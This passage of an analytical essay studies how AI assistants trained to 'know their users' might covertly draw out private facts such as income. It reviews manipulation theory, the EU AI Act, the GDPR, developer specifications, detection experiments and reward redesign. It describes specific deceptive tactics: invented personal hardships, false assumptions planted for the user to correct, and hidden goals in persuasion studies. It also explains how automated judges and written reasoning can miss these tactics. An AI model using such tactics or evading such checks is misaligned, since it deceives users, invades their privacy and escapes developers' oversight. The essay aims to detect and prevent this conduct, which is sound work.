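| False assumption | Yes | Yes, unless it is an honest mistake | Yes | Strong case, though the harm varies | Yes |
| Silent inference | No | No | No | No | No, but it can help later manipulation |

The criteria give different results for the bare question about income because its effect depends on what the user assumes. If income did affect the recommendation, the user would be right to assume so, and most of the objections would disappear. The same words can therefore be manipulative toward one user and harmless toward another.

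The false assumption misleads users about the assistant rather than their own finances. They know they can't afford a personal trainer, but they think the assistant has made a mistake. If it really had made one, it would not be manipulating them by Noggle's criterion. The criterion also gives little reason to call an assistant manipulative for truthfully saying "I know things have been tight" to a user who has mentioned this before. On the hidden-influence view, the remark would still be objectionable if the assistant made it only to get more details.

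According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks instead that no set of conditions defines manipulation, and that influences can resemble clear cases more or less closely. An influence is closer to the clear cases if it exploits a weakness, hides how it works, has effects the person doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in that situation. The invented story has most of these features and the bare question only some, which may be why people's judgments about the bare question vary.

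### Kindness, invented lives and silent guesses

The criteria differ more on a warm reply than on the bare question. Suppose the assistant tells the user with the bad knee, "That sounds painful, and it must be frustrating to give up running." For Noggle, this isn't manipulation if the speaker thinks sympathy is appropriate here. El-Sayed and colleagues would see some risk, because the sentence may suggest a feeling that the assistant doesn't have. Klenk's judgment would depend on why the assistant wrote it.

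When a person draws us out, we judge whether they are manipulating us partly by whether their kindness is sincere. We know too little about an assistant's inner life for that to help much, but we can check whether it stays kind when it has nothing to gain. If its sympathy fades after the user declines to discuss money, the user has reason to feel used, but if it stays as considerate as before, it probably isn't using kindness to get information.

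The criteria agree that the invented story is manipulative, but for different reasons, which matter when the story changes. Many users know that a program has never had a gym membership, so they acquire no false belief and the charge of deception is weaker. But if they respond anyway, out of habit, the story still gets an answer without giving them a reason to provide one. Klenk quotes Allen Wood, who found it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived.

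A true remark can draw someone out just as an invented one can. In Youngme Moon's experiment, a computer told people about its unused processing speed before asking about their disappointments. An assistant could truthfully mention that many people find gyms expensive, then wait for the user to respond. A rule against lying would prohibit an invented story about a hard winter but allow the remark about gyms. Whether that remark is objectionable depends on whether it helps the user decide something or only gets them talking.

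Silent inference passes every test in the table because the assistant isn't trying to make the user do anything. But a user might mind it more than a blunt question, which they could decline to answer. This is a reason not to treat "manipulative" as the only serious criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Here that right would most obviously be privacy, which an assistant can infringe without influencing anyone.

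Inference can also enable manipulation. An assistant that guesses a user is lonely could then pick the story most likely to appeal to a lonely person. The guess would become part of a hidden influence, even though making it did not itself influence the user.

### Don't friends do this too?

Friendly conversation invites people to talk about themselves. Someone who mentions their money troubles to a friend may well hope the friend will feel able to mention theirs. If the assistant is manipulating people when it draws them out, it can seem that friends are too.

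Several philosophers would accept this. Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and counts as manipulation the small things people do to calm each other's insecurities. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are often harmless and even valuable, and that falling in love may require some of each. On these views, the invented story may not be wrong even if it is manipulative.

The two conversations still differ. The friend's troubles are usually real, and mentioning them gives up some privacy. The friend would often have mentioned them even without learning anything in return. The assistant invented its hard winter, so it gives up no privacy by telling the story. If it learned the tactic from a reward for knowing users, training reinforced the story because it got users to reveal things about themselves.

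The fact that every conversation invites some disclosure also doesn't excuse manipulating people into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument by pointing out that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, although an assistant will always sound more or less friendly, a developer doesn't have to reward it for a tone chosen to make people reveal things.

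Whether drawing someone out is manipulative also depends on what they have agreed to. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Poker players, for example, accept bluffing. A companion app user may have asked for a character with a past, in which case stories about that past are part of what they wanted. Someone who asks for exercise advice has agreed to talk about their knee and their schedule, but not to trade confidences with a program that is filling in a profile.

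Most philosophers think that other considerations can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. If an assistant suspected that a user was in danger at home, and a direct question could frighten them into silence, a roundabout approach might be justified. It is hard to make a similar case for manipulating a user who needs a yoga routine into revealing their income.

### Would it work if the user knew why?

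One simple test is whether a tactic would still work if the assistant stated its purpose. A question asked with its true reason passes, since the purpose is already stated. Pretending to assume something so that the user will correct it fails, because few people would respond as intended to "I don't know whether you can afford a trainer, so I'll say that you can and see if you correct me."

The test can also show how much a tactic depends on concealment. In the earlier invented example, the answer rate falls from 90% to 30% when the assistant admits that income is irrelevant, so two-thirds of the answers depend on the user not knowing it is irrelevant.

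Exchanging confidences can still work when both people know the purpose, as it did in Arthur Aron's experiments. It would probably work less well if the assistant invented its story, because the assistant would also have to say that it made the story up to learn about the user's finances.

But some manipulative tactics pass the test. Janice's father could tell her he is trying to make her feel guilty, and she might still cancel her trip. Klenk also imagines Zaire, a marketing expert who does not plan to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly how and why companies are targeting her, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Similarly, an assistant might get an answer by saying openly that it would be hurt if the user refused.

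It also rules out some innocent behavior. Someone planning a surprise party has to hide why they are asking whether a friend is free on Saturday. The question would stop working if the friend knew its purpose, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative.

A better test is whether the user would object if they learned both the purpose and the method. The friend with the surprise party probably wouldn't, but Janice might. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar approach for recommendation systems, which could ask people how they want to be influenced and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Later approval is weaker evidence, because the influence may have produced it. This is less of a problem when the assistant is eliciting a fact like the user's income, which doesn't change when they reveal it. People would still disagree about which methods they mind.

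If a tactic would stop working if the user were told its purpose, that is a warning sign, and someone should find out why. The developer still has to consider whether a tactic that would keep working relies on guilt or pressure.

### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The prohibition covers subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques."

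The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the prohibition applies only to systems that meet all of these conditions.

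The invented story could satisfy most of them. It is deceptive, and it may lead a user to reveal an income they would have kept to themselves. But a fitness assistant that knows a user's income will rarely cause them significant harm. The harm might be significant if the company passed the information to a lender that exploits people in debt, or if the assistant drew out something that could get the user fired.

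The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about a draft of the law, proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful manipulation, though it cautioned that covertness is a useful proxy that can be misleading. Intent in this sense separates a systematic pattern from a chance event and does not require a humanlike mind. The Commission likewise accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. A company could not defend itself just by saying that nobody asked for the invented stories.

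The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect it for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and it must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require. These requirements apply even when the processing doesn't distort anyone's behavior or cause significant harm.

The difference is clearest for the income of the user with the bad knee. If the purpose is to recommend an exercise, the company doesn't need to know it, so collecting it is a problem under the data minimization rule even if the assistant asks openly. Using the invented story would add a second problem, because misleading people to get their data is hard to call fair or transparent.

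Silent inference passed every test in the table, but the GDPR can still apply to it. An estimate of an identifiable person's income is personal data even if the person never stated it. The injury is health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Even though the injury is plainly relevant to the advice, the company would need a further legal basis, such as the user's explicit consent.

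The GDPR's weak point is that companies define their own purpose for collecting data. A company that says it collects data "to recommend safe exercise" has little room to ask about income, but one that says it wants "to personalize your experience" could argue that almost any fact is relevant. Regulators expect purposes to be more specific than that, but the dispute would be about the wording of a privacy notice that most users will not have read when the assistant starts to confide in them.

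### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI.

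These promises seem to address organized abuse more directly than a small untruth in a conversation about exercise. The document's rules against lying and against steering users toward the model's own agenda are closer to this case. A user-knowledge reward makes the second rule harder to interpret because the agenda of learning the user's income would come from the developer's training, though the user would have just as much reason to object.

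Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers manipulation in more detail. It prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason. Claude may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's requirement that emotions suit the situation. The constitution also prohibits creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. That would bar Claude from hinting, as Scharff did, that it knows more than it does.

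The document includes a version of the stated-purpose test. Claude should take any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Companies that build products with Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against its users, for example by having it manipulate users against their interests or collect their data illegally.

Claude's honesty rules apply to sincere statements. If a user asks Claude to play a character who had a hard winter, Claude is not lying when the character talks about it. It would be harder to defend a fitness company that gave Claude such a character when the user hadn't asked for one, especially if the character's troubles always seemed to match what the company wanted to know.

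Written rules affect training only if the developer rewards the model for following them. An assistant could receive one score for obeying the rules and another for knowing its user, and training would balance the two. A grader that checks for lies should catch the story about the gym membership if it is told the speaker is an AI. It could easily miss the bare question about income, which contains no false statement and looks like an ordinary attempt to help.

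## How to detect covert elicitation

A single conversation rarely shows why an assistant asked about income. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing, such as the assistant's training or what the user has been told, and seeing what else changes.

At least five tests could help. Nobody appears to have run any of them in full on an assistant with a user-knowledge reward.

| Test | What it measures | Closest work so far |
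|---|---|---|
| Train the same model with and without the reward | Whether the reward causes the tactic | Wan and colleagues trained both versions but did not count covert moves |
| Count attempts to learn irrelevant facts | Curiosity beyond the task | Wan and colleagues found fewer irrelevant questions after training |
| Look for invented first-person experience | One kind of deception | Proposal |
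| Ask users afterwards what they revealed | How much they failed to notice | Standard in experiments on the Scharff technique; one small pilot with an AI assistant |
| Tell a random half of users the purpose | How far a tactic depends on concealment | Proposal |

### Training the model twice

If the reward causes a tactic, models trained with the reward should use it more often than models trained without it. A developer could train several copies of one model with the user-knowledge reward and several without it, have them all talk to the same users, and compare how often each group uses invented stories and false assumptions.

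Wan and colleagues already have conversations from both kinds of assistant, so counting attempts at covert elicitation would take little work. However, an assistant has little reason to elicit information covertly from users who never refuse a question.

Kaneko and colleagues changed an assistant's memory instead of its reward, but their experiment is a good model for the comparison. The simulated users made the same requests whether or not the assistant had memory. In the first session the memory was still empty, so the two versions should have behaved alike, and users revealed an exact attribute value at similar rates, in 14.3% and 13.9% of their messages. After 80 sessions, a model that read the accumulated notes could infer about 59% of the users' attributes when the assistant had memory and 53% when it didn't.

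A short test can give the wrong result. With one of the four models, memory made users' attributes *harder* to infer for up to about the first half of the 80 sessions, because conversations with memory were shorter.

Chance also affects training, so two copies with identical rewards can end up behaving differently. If researchers compare only one copy trained under each reward, they could mistake a chance difference for an effect of the reward. An assistant that learns more about users after training may simply have become better at asking open questions, so researchers have to count the tactics it uses as well as the facts it learns.

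### Facts the assistant does not need

Once a user has told the fitness assistant about a bad knee, their income no longer affects the recommendation, so any further attempt to learn it serves some other purpose. An assistant that asks questions only to give good advice should bring up money mainly with users whose recommendation depends on it.

This count can be too high or too low. It can include questions that aren't covert, such as small talk about a user's dog or an irrelevant question that the assistant openly calls irrelevant. It would also miss cases where an assistant uses an invented story to learn something it needs, such as whether the user has an injury.

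A useful follow-up is to give the assistant the fact in advance. If it mentions a hard winter in 12% of conversations when the user's income is missing from its notes, but in only 2% when the income is there, the story is probably a way to elicit the income and not just a habit. The developer can run this check on a finished model without training another one.

### Invented experiences

An AI assistant has no body, family or personal past, so any claim to have one is false. A developer can search existing logs for such claims without working out why the assistant made them.

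Some of these claims are harmless. Users ask for cover letters and short stories in the first person, and some ask the assistant to play a character, so a search should exclude such text. It will still flag an assistant that tells someone who wants a playlist that it loves jazz, which is untrue but doesn't elicit any information from the user.

More seriously, an assistant can pass this test and still use other covert tactics. It could tell stories about other people, as Zhan and colleagues instructed their reciprocal chatbot to do, or state a false assumption about the user.

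Researchers can test whether a story draws information out of a user by removing it and seeing what the user says instead. Kaneko and colleagues did this with remarks that presumed something about the user. They had a second model cut the remarks from a reply, then generated the simulated user's next message in response to each version. Cutting the remarks removed most of the reply's effect on what the user disclosed next. People who checked 60 of the edits found that 88% had removed the right material and left the rest alone.

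A real person who answers the same message twice will remember the first time, so with real users the researchers would have to show the story to a random half of them and compare the two groups.

### Asking users what they revealed

In experiments on the Scharff technique, researchers ask participants what they think they revealed. Researchers studying AI assistants could ask users the same question and compare their answers with the transcripts.

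Kaneko and colleagues asked a simpler version of this question in their pilot. After 30 sessions, the assistant was right about 34 of the 64 facts that the researchers had asked the eight participants not to state. Participants did not recall stating nine of those 34 facts, and the nine were spread across seven of the eight people.

Users who don't remember telling the assistant their occupation may be right, because it could have inferred the occupation from clues. The questionnaire shows unnoticed elicitation only when the transcript contains the disclosure and the user either doesn't remember making it or thought the assistant already knew.

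People are also poor judges of what a text reveals, even when nobody is trying to elicit information from them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from them. The participants did only a little better than chance. Users would misjudge what they had revealed even to a fully transparent assistant, so the useful measure is how much more they misjudge it after talking to the assistant under test.

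Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for this questionnaire, because people in Zhang and colleagues' Beijing study often gave good ratings to chatbots that were covertly drawing facts out of them.

### Telling half the users the purpose

A more direct way to test whether a tactic depends on concealment is to tell some users about it. Suppose 200 people with bad knees ask the fitness assistant for advice, and a randomly chosen half first read this notice: "This assistant will try to learn your income, which does not affect its advice. It may tell you a story about money to get you talking." The notice appears outside the chat, so the assistant has no information about who has read it.

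Say that 70 of the 100 uninformed users reveal their income and 40 of the 100 informed users do. The gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 30 points, from about 17 to 43. Zero is well outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With the same percentages but only 20 people in each group, the interval would run from about 1 to 59 points, and we would learn little about the size of the effect.

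Because people were randomly assigned to read the notice, it very probably caused the gap. But the notice both revealed the assistant's purpose and made people think about privacy just before they started typing, and some would have held back after any privacy reminder. To reduce this kind of bias, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) told participants about the study's privacy goals only afterwards.

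A third group could help separate the two effects by reading a general reminder, such as "Conversations with this assistant may be stored", with no mention of income or stories. If 55 of 100 reveal their income, the reminder accounts for 15 of the 30 points, and learning what this assistant is trying to do accounts for the other 15. The interval for that second effect is about 1 to 29 points, so the experiment would need more people. With 400 in each group, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 22.

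Some of the worry is justified, though, because someone who learns that an exercise program is meant to find out their income for no good reason should be more careful. Comparing against the third group corrects only for the worry that any mention of privacy would cause.

Counting answers can understate the effect if informed users lie instead of refusing. Suppose ten of the 40 informed users who name an income make it up, and all 70 uninformed users who name one tell the truth. The gap in true disclosures is then 40 points, not 30. To detect this, the researchers would need to check answers against an independent record, as Zhan and colleagues did for age and country.

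A small gap doesn't rule out covert elicitation. People may have skipped the notice, so the researchers should ask them what it said. The assistant may also have switched to another tactic when informed users became guarded. A tactic that relies on guilt can work even on people who know it is being used.

The experiments in London and Beijing in effect covered only the uninformed half of this test. Researchers could add the other half without building a new chatbot or exposing anyone to more deception than those participants accepted.

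### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

A much larger experiment has measured how far a model manipulates people, but it tested what they believed and did, not what they disclosed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

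Participants considered a question of public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again. They could then act on their view. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned afterwards.

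About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In one version, it was instructed to use manipulative techniques. In the other, it was given the goal but no techniques, and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its *propensity*) separately from how much people changed (its *efficacy*). To measure propensity, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only the hidden goal.

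To measure efficacy, the studies compared people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. In the policy studies, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Using manipulative cues more than three times as often had no clear additional effect.

Results differed for the other topics. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing views, but not at reversing them or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, the version without those instructions strengthened views less than the cards did. Within the conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

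These results are a good reason to measure how often an assistant uses a tactic separately from how much it learns that way. One assistant might tell invented stories constantly and learn nothing from them, while another tells very few and learns a great deal. Counting stories alone would wrongly rank the first assistant as the one that elicits more.

However, the efficacy figures don't isolate the effect of manipulation. People who talked to the model also heard ordinary arguments and could ask questions, which the cards did not allow. Every version of the model that talked to participants had a hidden goal, so there is no baseline for the 8.8% figure from a model without one. The figure does suggest that a goal can be enough to produce some manipulative cues without anyone asking for them.

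### Measuring disclosure instead of belief

To adapt this experiment to covert elicitation, the researchers would record whether the user revealed a particular piece of information and whether it was true, instead of measuring change on the 100-point scale. They would probably need people's real information, since nobody has much reason to protect an invented income. They would therefore need participants' consent to some kind of deception, and they would have to store the data carefully and let participants withdraw it.

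The list of cues would also have to change. The "false promises" cue would cover an assistant that wrongly says it will forget everything, but none of the eight cues covers an assistant that invents an experience, states a false assumption so that the user will correct it, or pretends not to care about the answer.

The cards would no longer be a sensible comparison, because they contain no questions. A better comparison is an assistant that asks the same users for the same fact and truthfully explains why it is asking. If it learns as much as the covert assistant, the covert assistant learned nothing extra by concealing its purpose.

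Akbulut and colleagues put the hidden goal in the model's instructions, but a user-knowledge reward would instill it through training. The most important change is therefore to give the trained and untrained models the same ordinary instructions, such as "Help the user choose an exercise", and compare their behavior.

Researchers should also test more than one topic and country. Indian participants differed significantly from British and American ones on most measures. People in different places may differ as much over what is too private to tell an assistant.

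### Guessing facts from messages

Scoring only the facts that people state outright would miss much of what they reveal. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) tests for a related problem, in which assistants indirectly disclose private facts when they write to other people on a user's behalf. An assistant that books a hotel for someone with diabetes might never name the illness but ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, from which the hotel can infer the diabetes.

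The test has 950 cases, which combine ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten everyday tasks. The assistant receives the user's stored memories and a message to answer. A second model then reads only the reply and guesses up to three private attributes of the message's sender. High blood pressure counts as an attribute, but asking for a meal with less salt does not.

Some guesses would be right by luck or because of something else in the user's background. Huang and colleagues therefore repeat each case without the sensitive memories and subtract the new success rate from the original to get the leakage those memories caused.

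This figure ranged from 19.4% to 61.3% across the five models tested. When the instructions warned against oversharing, three of the models named the attribute outright in less than 1% of cases, but the second model could still guess it in 16% to 25%. These are worst-case figures, because each assistant wrote five replies and a case counted as a leak if any of them revealed the attribute.

Researchers could apply the idea to elicitation by having the second model read what the *user* writes. Suppose it correctly guesses the income of 45% of users who talked to the assistant trained with the reward and 30% of similar users who talked to the one trained without it. The 15-point difference would measure how much more the rewarded assistant led people to reveal, including through hints. Researchers would change the assistant because they can't remove a sensitive memory from a real person.

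*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* provides part of a method for detecting covert elicitation. In the study, a model read 240 simulated conversations and tried to recover 21 attributes of each user. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, and up to three guesses recovered 41%. But the study used only one chatbot, so the results can't show whether the chatbot's manner led users to reveal more.

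The simulated users revealed about as many attributes per conversation as patients in real counseling sessions, 9.03 against 9.11, but the disclosure rates differed significantly for 17 of the 21 attributes. A realistic total therefore doesn't show that simulated users disclose each attribute at a realistic rate.

The guessing test would still count facts that the assistant had good reason to ask about. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem and counted only cases where the task did not require the sensitive information. They had three language models judge which of the users' stated constraints each task had to respect. The models agreed on 94.5% of 660 judgments, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. This procedure could also help identify which facts a fitness assistant does not need. But it is easier to judge whether a stated constraint, such as a special diet, matters to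 a task than whether someone's income might.

If the second model reads only the user's messages, it can miss facts that the user confirms without stating. For example, if the assistant remarks that money must be tight and the user replies "Yes, exactly", the reply alone reveals almost nothing. The second model has to see the remark as well, but then it may simply adopt the assistant's guess. One solution is to have it guess about the user before and after seeing the reply, and count only the change.

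The result also depends on how good the guesser is, so a weak guesser can make an assistant look safer than it is. When Kaneko and colleagues repeated their analysis with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the guesser, it inferred more from the same notes, and the average gap between assistants with and without memory grew from 6.0 to 7.8 points.

### Automated judges

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so most of these tests would rely on a language model to classify them. Such models do well on clear cases. When Akbulut and colleagues compared theirs with university experts on replies that plainly did or did not contain a manipulative cue, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a second set of mostly borderline replies, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time.

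The experts didn't settle the matter. On a small sample of the borderline replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the ordinary raters was −0.046. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts than laypeople are. They are right, but 0.15 is still low, and such wide disagreement suggests that the categories themselves are unclear.

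Judges do better with narrower questions. Kaneko and colleagues' judge matched people's labels 92% of the time when deciding whether a user had stated or confirmed an attribute. Deciding whether the assistant's reply had presumed something, asked for confirmation or merely mentioned a fact was harder, and agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So it is probably better to ask a judge "Does the assistant claim a personal experience?" than "Is the assistant manipulating the user?"

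Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when the tactic is rare. The figures for the clear cases imply that Akbulut and colleagues' judge caught 94% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If 100 of every 10,000 replies contained a covert tactic, a judge with the same error rates would correctly flag 94 replies and wrongly flag about 495, so only about one flag in six would be right.

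Ordinary warmth probably causes many of these errors. "That sounds painful" could be plain sympathy or an attempt to keep someone talking, and the judge can't tell which from the words alone. Developers can estimate how often this causes errors by running the judge on friendly conversations in which the assistant has nothing left to learn about the user. If the judge flags these conversations as often as others, it is detecting friendliness rather than elicitation.

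Comparing two assistants removes some false alarms, since the judge will make similar mistakes about both. The comparison doesn't help if training made one of them warmer.

Some evidence appears only when a developer compares many conversations, so a judge that reads them one at a time would miss it. A single invented story about the assistant's own hard winter might be a harmless slip. A pattern is harder to explain as a slip, such as when the assistant tells one user that it has a bad knee and another that it runs marathons, and each story resembles that user's life. The assistant might also tell such stories only to users who have just declined a question, or become less warm once users refuse to discuss money.

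A developer could look for such patterns by recording, for each story, its subject, what the assistant didn't yet know about the user, and whether the user had been guarded. If the assistant tells stories about money mostly when it doesn't know the user's income, and about injuries mostly when it doesn't know the user's health, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. But some patterns will appear by chance in a large enough set of conversations, so the developer should use one set of logs to choose which patterns to look for and another to test them.

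A model's written reasoning may not show the tactic either, so finding no plan there is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

### Warning users before they reply

The tests so far would help developers and researchers, usually after users have revealed something. A tool that warns users before they send a message could help them while they can still delete a sentence.

University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly 250,000 messages that people had sent to AI systems. The researchers had an advanced model mark more than 150,000 phrases that revealed something private and briefly explain what each one revealed. They then used the data to train small models that could run on a person's own device. Such a model might one day warn users before they send private information, but the work is preliminary.

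Running on the device matters because sending a draft to an outside company for checking already discloses it. The tool's ability to catch hints matters too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants who rewrote texts to stop a model from inferring a given attribute succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing, their most common method, was the least effective, while vaguer wording worked better. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details, did worse than the participants, and ChatGPT did better than both.

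These tools check the user's message but not what led to it. The user with the bad knee would get a warning for mentioning the rent and also for mentioning the knee, which the assistant needs to know about. People who see a warning on every useful message will probably learn to dismiss all the warnings.

A tool for detecting covert elicitation would read the assistant's last few messages as well as the user's draft. It might display the warning, "You are about to mention your income. The assistant brought up money, and your exercise plan doesn't depend on it." The user could still send the message, but would then be sharing the fact by choice. The tool would need a way to determine independently what the task requires, and it would have to be provided by someone other than the company that trained the assistant to learn about its users.

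## Changing what the reward pays for

A developer can change the assistant's incentives by rewarding it for better advice instead of for knowing more about the user. A warning before the user presses send does not change those incentives.

### Rewarding better advice

In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard described how to value information. For an assistant, the value of a fact is the expected improvement in its best advice from knowing that fact.

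Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how well an exercise plan suits the user. The fitness assistant's plans score 0.6 on average before it knows about the bad knee and 0.8 afterwards, so it earns a reward of 0.2 for learning about the injury. Learning the user's income doesn't improve the plans, so it earns nothing. If the developer also subtracts 0.05 for each sensitive fact the assistant learns, learning the income reduces its reward by 0.05. Asking about the injury, which is also sensitive, still earns a net reward of 0.15.

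Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to the final quality of the advice minus its starting quality and any penalties. CURIO's differenced bonuses add up the same way, but they track the classifier's accuracy instead of the quality of the advice. The assistant still gets feedback after every turn, but it gains nothing from filling in parts of the user's profile that don't improve the advice.

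It is hard to work out how good the advice would have been without the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by running a practice conversation several times from the same point. In some runs the model first asks a particular question, and in others it continues freely. The difference in average task score is the value of the question. In the paper's example, an assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about a deadline could help with the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about them but couldn't help.

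The training method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question for how much the answer changes the model's beliefs about the user's goal. On a travel task, a model trained this way scored 43.8%, compared with 63.7% for the model trained on the value of questions and 50.5% for the best of the other methods tested. The model trained on the value of questions had the highest average in all ten settings, though its lead was less than a point in two of them.

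The method requires the same user to go through the same moment repeatedly, which only a simulated user can do. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a less demanding comparison. It removes the user's reply from the record and measures how much this lowers the probability a second model assigns to the correct answer. The second model never changes, so the reward doesn't drift as the assistant learns. But someone still has to know the correct answer, and nobody knows the correct exercise plan for a real person.

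An assistant can also estimate a question's value during the conversation, without special training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold the user can set. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a small model rewarded for relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

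So asking less doesn't have to make the help worse. But these experiments were mostly about what users wanted done, not facts they would prefer to keep private, and none measured how often assistants used covert tactics.

### Charging for sensitive facts

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a penalty on questions. Its agent handles a series of tasks, such as booking flights and restaurants, for simulated users with 27 attributes. To decide what to ask, the agent estimates how much each fact would help, then subtracts one penalty for the user's effort and another for the fact's sensitivity.

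Removing the sensitivity penalty raised measured disclosure risk from 0.058 to 0.092. Total usefulness over ten tasks changed by only 0.007, out of about 7.1, so the penalty had almost no effect on personalization. However, the simulated users refused to answer the most sensitive questions in every version, so the penalty could affect only the milder ones.

An agent that asked about everything achieved slightly more raw usefulness, 7.26 against 7.11, but asked more than three times as many questions. After subtracting penalties for asking, it did worse than an agent that asked nothing, though that ranking depends on the penalties the researchers chose. A language model told to pick the facts most worth knowing collected every irrelevant attribute, such as a favorite color, while the agent that calculated the value of each attribute collected none. This result depends less on the choice of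 penalties.

Wang and colleagues used the penalty to choose questions and did not train a model with it. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) trains a model with a related reward, which discourages it from including disallowed personal attributes in emails and similar messages. The model's output often became more focused. However, the reward applies only to what an assistant passes on and does not address what it finds out.

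*LUNAR* (2026) found that the models that personalized most tended to protect privacy least, although six models did well on both. A language model scored the replies.

If the penalty is above 0.2, the fitness assistant would earn more reward by not asking about injuries at all, and might recommend jogging to someone with a bad knee. The penalty also has to cover facts that another model could guess from what the user says, because otherwise the assistant could avoid it by collecting hints.

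### Correlated, future and profitable facts

The value of information is a poor guide when irrelevant facts are linked to relevant ones. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that sensitive attributes are closely connected to one another, and are essential to some tasks but redundant in others.

Suppose people with heavy manual jobs have bad knees more often. If the assistant learns the user's occupation first, the expected quality of its plan might rise from 0.6 to 0.63, and learning about the knee would then raise it to 0.8. The two gains add up to 0.2, the same as the assistant would earn by asking about the knee alone. Without a penalty for each fact learned, the reward doesn't favor asking only about the knee. With a penalty of 0.05 per fact, the assistant earns 0.10 for learning both facts and 0.15 for learning only about the knee.

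Memory creates another problem, because a fact that is useless today may help later. Suppose knowing the user's income would improve each future plan by 0.02. After three plans, the total gain of 0.06 exceeds the 0.05 penalty for collecting that fact. A company could therefore justify collecting almost anything by assuming enough future requests.

This does happen with legitimate preferences. Over 20 tasks in Wang and colleagues' simulation, about a third of the missing facts worth asking for were worth it only because the agent could reuse them. Their agent collected 80% of these facts, whereas a planner that knew the future collected 45% and gained more from them. The planner never had to ask for a fact before the first task that used it. So, at least in this simulation, an assistant could count future benefits and still wait to ask about income until the user wants help choosing a gym.

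The most serious problem is whose benefit the reward counts. Suppose the provider adds advertising revenue to the quality of the advice, and knowing the user's income brings in revenue worth 0.08 on the same scale. Learning the income then raises the reward by 0.03 after the charge, so the same formula once again encourages the assistant to learn it. A larger charge would remove this gain, but it would also discourage questions that help the user a little. It is better to leave revenue out of the reward and have someone outside the advertising business check that it stays out.

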